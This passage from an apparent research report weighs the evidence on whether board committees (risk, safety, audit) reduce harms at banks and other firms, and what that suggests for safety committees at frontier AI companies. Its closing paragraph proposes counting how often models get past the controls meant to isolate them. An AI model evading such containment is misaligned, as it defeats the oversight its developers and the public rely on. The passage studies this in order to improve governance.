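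The evidence on committees themselves is weaker. Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, studied the 200 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange from 2009 to 2021. Companies with a corporate social responsibility committee had 0.68 fewer serious injuries (those that made someone miss at least a day of work) per million hours worked the following year. After the researchers accounted for each company's safety policies, training, staff and certification, the difference shrank to 0.44 and could easily have been due to chance. The committees may have reduced injuries by encouraging these measures, or careful companies may have been more likely to have both the committees and the measures.

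The Australian figures are doubtful because companies reported their own injuries and the injury analysis covers only 680 company-years, about half as many as the analysis of safety policies. The results also show fewer injuries in high-risk industries such as mining than elsewhere, so the figures may partly reflect how companies count injuries.

A study of 266 companies from 2002 to 2011 found that women directors had more influence on workplace safety when they held powerful positions on key committees, according to the University of Notre Dame's business school. Wowak, one of the researchers, said these directors felt more comfortable speaking up and got "better traction on their ideas".

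### Existence, authority, expertise and time

Most of the data show only that a committee exists, not whether it has any authority or the knowledge and time to use it.

| Study | Does it measure whether a committee exists? | Authority | Expertise and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Not separately | Only the chief risk officer's rank and pay | Whether any independent member had worked in finance; number of meetings |
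| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Stulz and colleagues | Yes, and whether the bank acted before the law | No, beyond reading some charters | Members' qualifications; time only through interviews |
| Adams and colleagues | Yes, for outsider-only committees | The share of the board's work and stated responsibilities that committees hold | Number of meetings |
| Frank | Yes | No | Directors' professional backgrounds |
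| Bentley and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

None of these studies measures whether a committee could stop a product that management wanted to sell, so they cannot show whether the SSC's right to halt a release makes it more effective than a committee that only advises. Adams and colleagues come closest by measuring the share of a board's work that committees do, but a committee can do nearly half of that work and still have all its decisions reversed. Meeting counts are also a poor measure of time, because they don't show whether the directors read the test results beforehand.

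Corporate disclosures about cybersecurity, which give a rough idea of where large companies might put responsibility for AI, have the same limitation. Radical Compliance's *Are Boards Getting Cyber Wrong?* (2025) reports an analysis by the software firm MyLogIQ of 464 companies in the S&P 500 index. In their 2025 proxy statements, the documents companies send stockholders before annual meetings, 70% said they assigned cybersecurity to the audit committee, up from 67% in 2023. Only 9% assigned it to the full board, down from 13%. These figures show which group of directors is responsible for cybersecurity, but not whether that group can overrule anyone or how much time an audit committee has for the subject after reviewing the accounts.

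Boards might well assign oversight of AI to their audit committees too, as Alphabet long did. Audit committee members have the advantage of being used to questioning management's figures. But if Stulz and colleagues are right about complex banks, a frontier AI company needs directors with different skills, and audit committees will rarely have such directors.

### How much of this applies to rare AI disasters

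Frank could study breaches because there were more than a thousand of them, but AI catastrophes would probably be too rare to study this way. Suppose each of ten AI companies has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a good safety committee halves that chance. If five of the companies have such a committee, the expected rate is one catastrophe every 40 years among those five and one every 20 years among the others. Researchers would need many decades of data to detect the difference, and by then the models and the committees would have changed greatly.

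The bank studies deal with much more ordinary events. A bank has 13 "worst days" every year, even in years when little goes wrong. The financial crisis was a rare and severe shock, and it is encouraging that Ellul and Yerramilli's committee measures mattered most then. But the same shock hit all 72 banks at once, so researchers can learn less from it than they could from 72 separate disasters. Share prices also mainly reflect losses to investors, while much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who own no shares in its developer.

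Injury rates have a similar weakness, because, as at BP's Texas City refinery, they can improve while the danger of an explosion remains.

The finding about expertise probably carries over to AI best, because the reason for it applies there at least as strongly. A director who cannot tell a good measure of risk from a bad one will struggle to challenge management at a bank or an AI company. The failure of the Dodd-Frank requirement suggests, more tentatively, that if lawmakers required every AI developer to have a safety committee, several committees might spend half their meetings on compliance. But a forced change in who sits on the board may have reduced injuries in Guo and Wang's study, so legal requirements may sometimes work.

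Researchers could learn more about AI committees by studying events that happen often enough to count. They could record how often models get past the controls meant to isolate them, how long a warning takes to reach a director, and how often a committee's questions lead to a new test. These figures would not directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, and a committee that encouraged honest reporting might make its company look worse at first. Companies would also have to publish the figures in a consistent form, including for models they never release.
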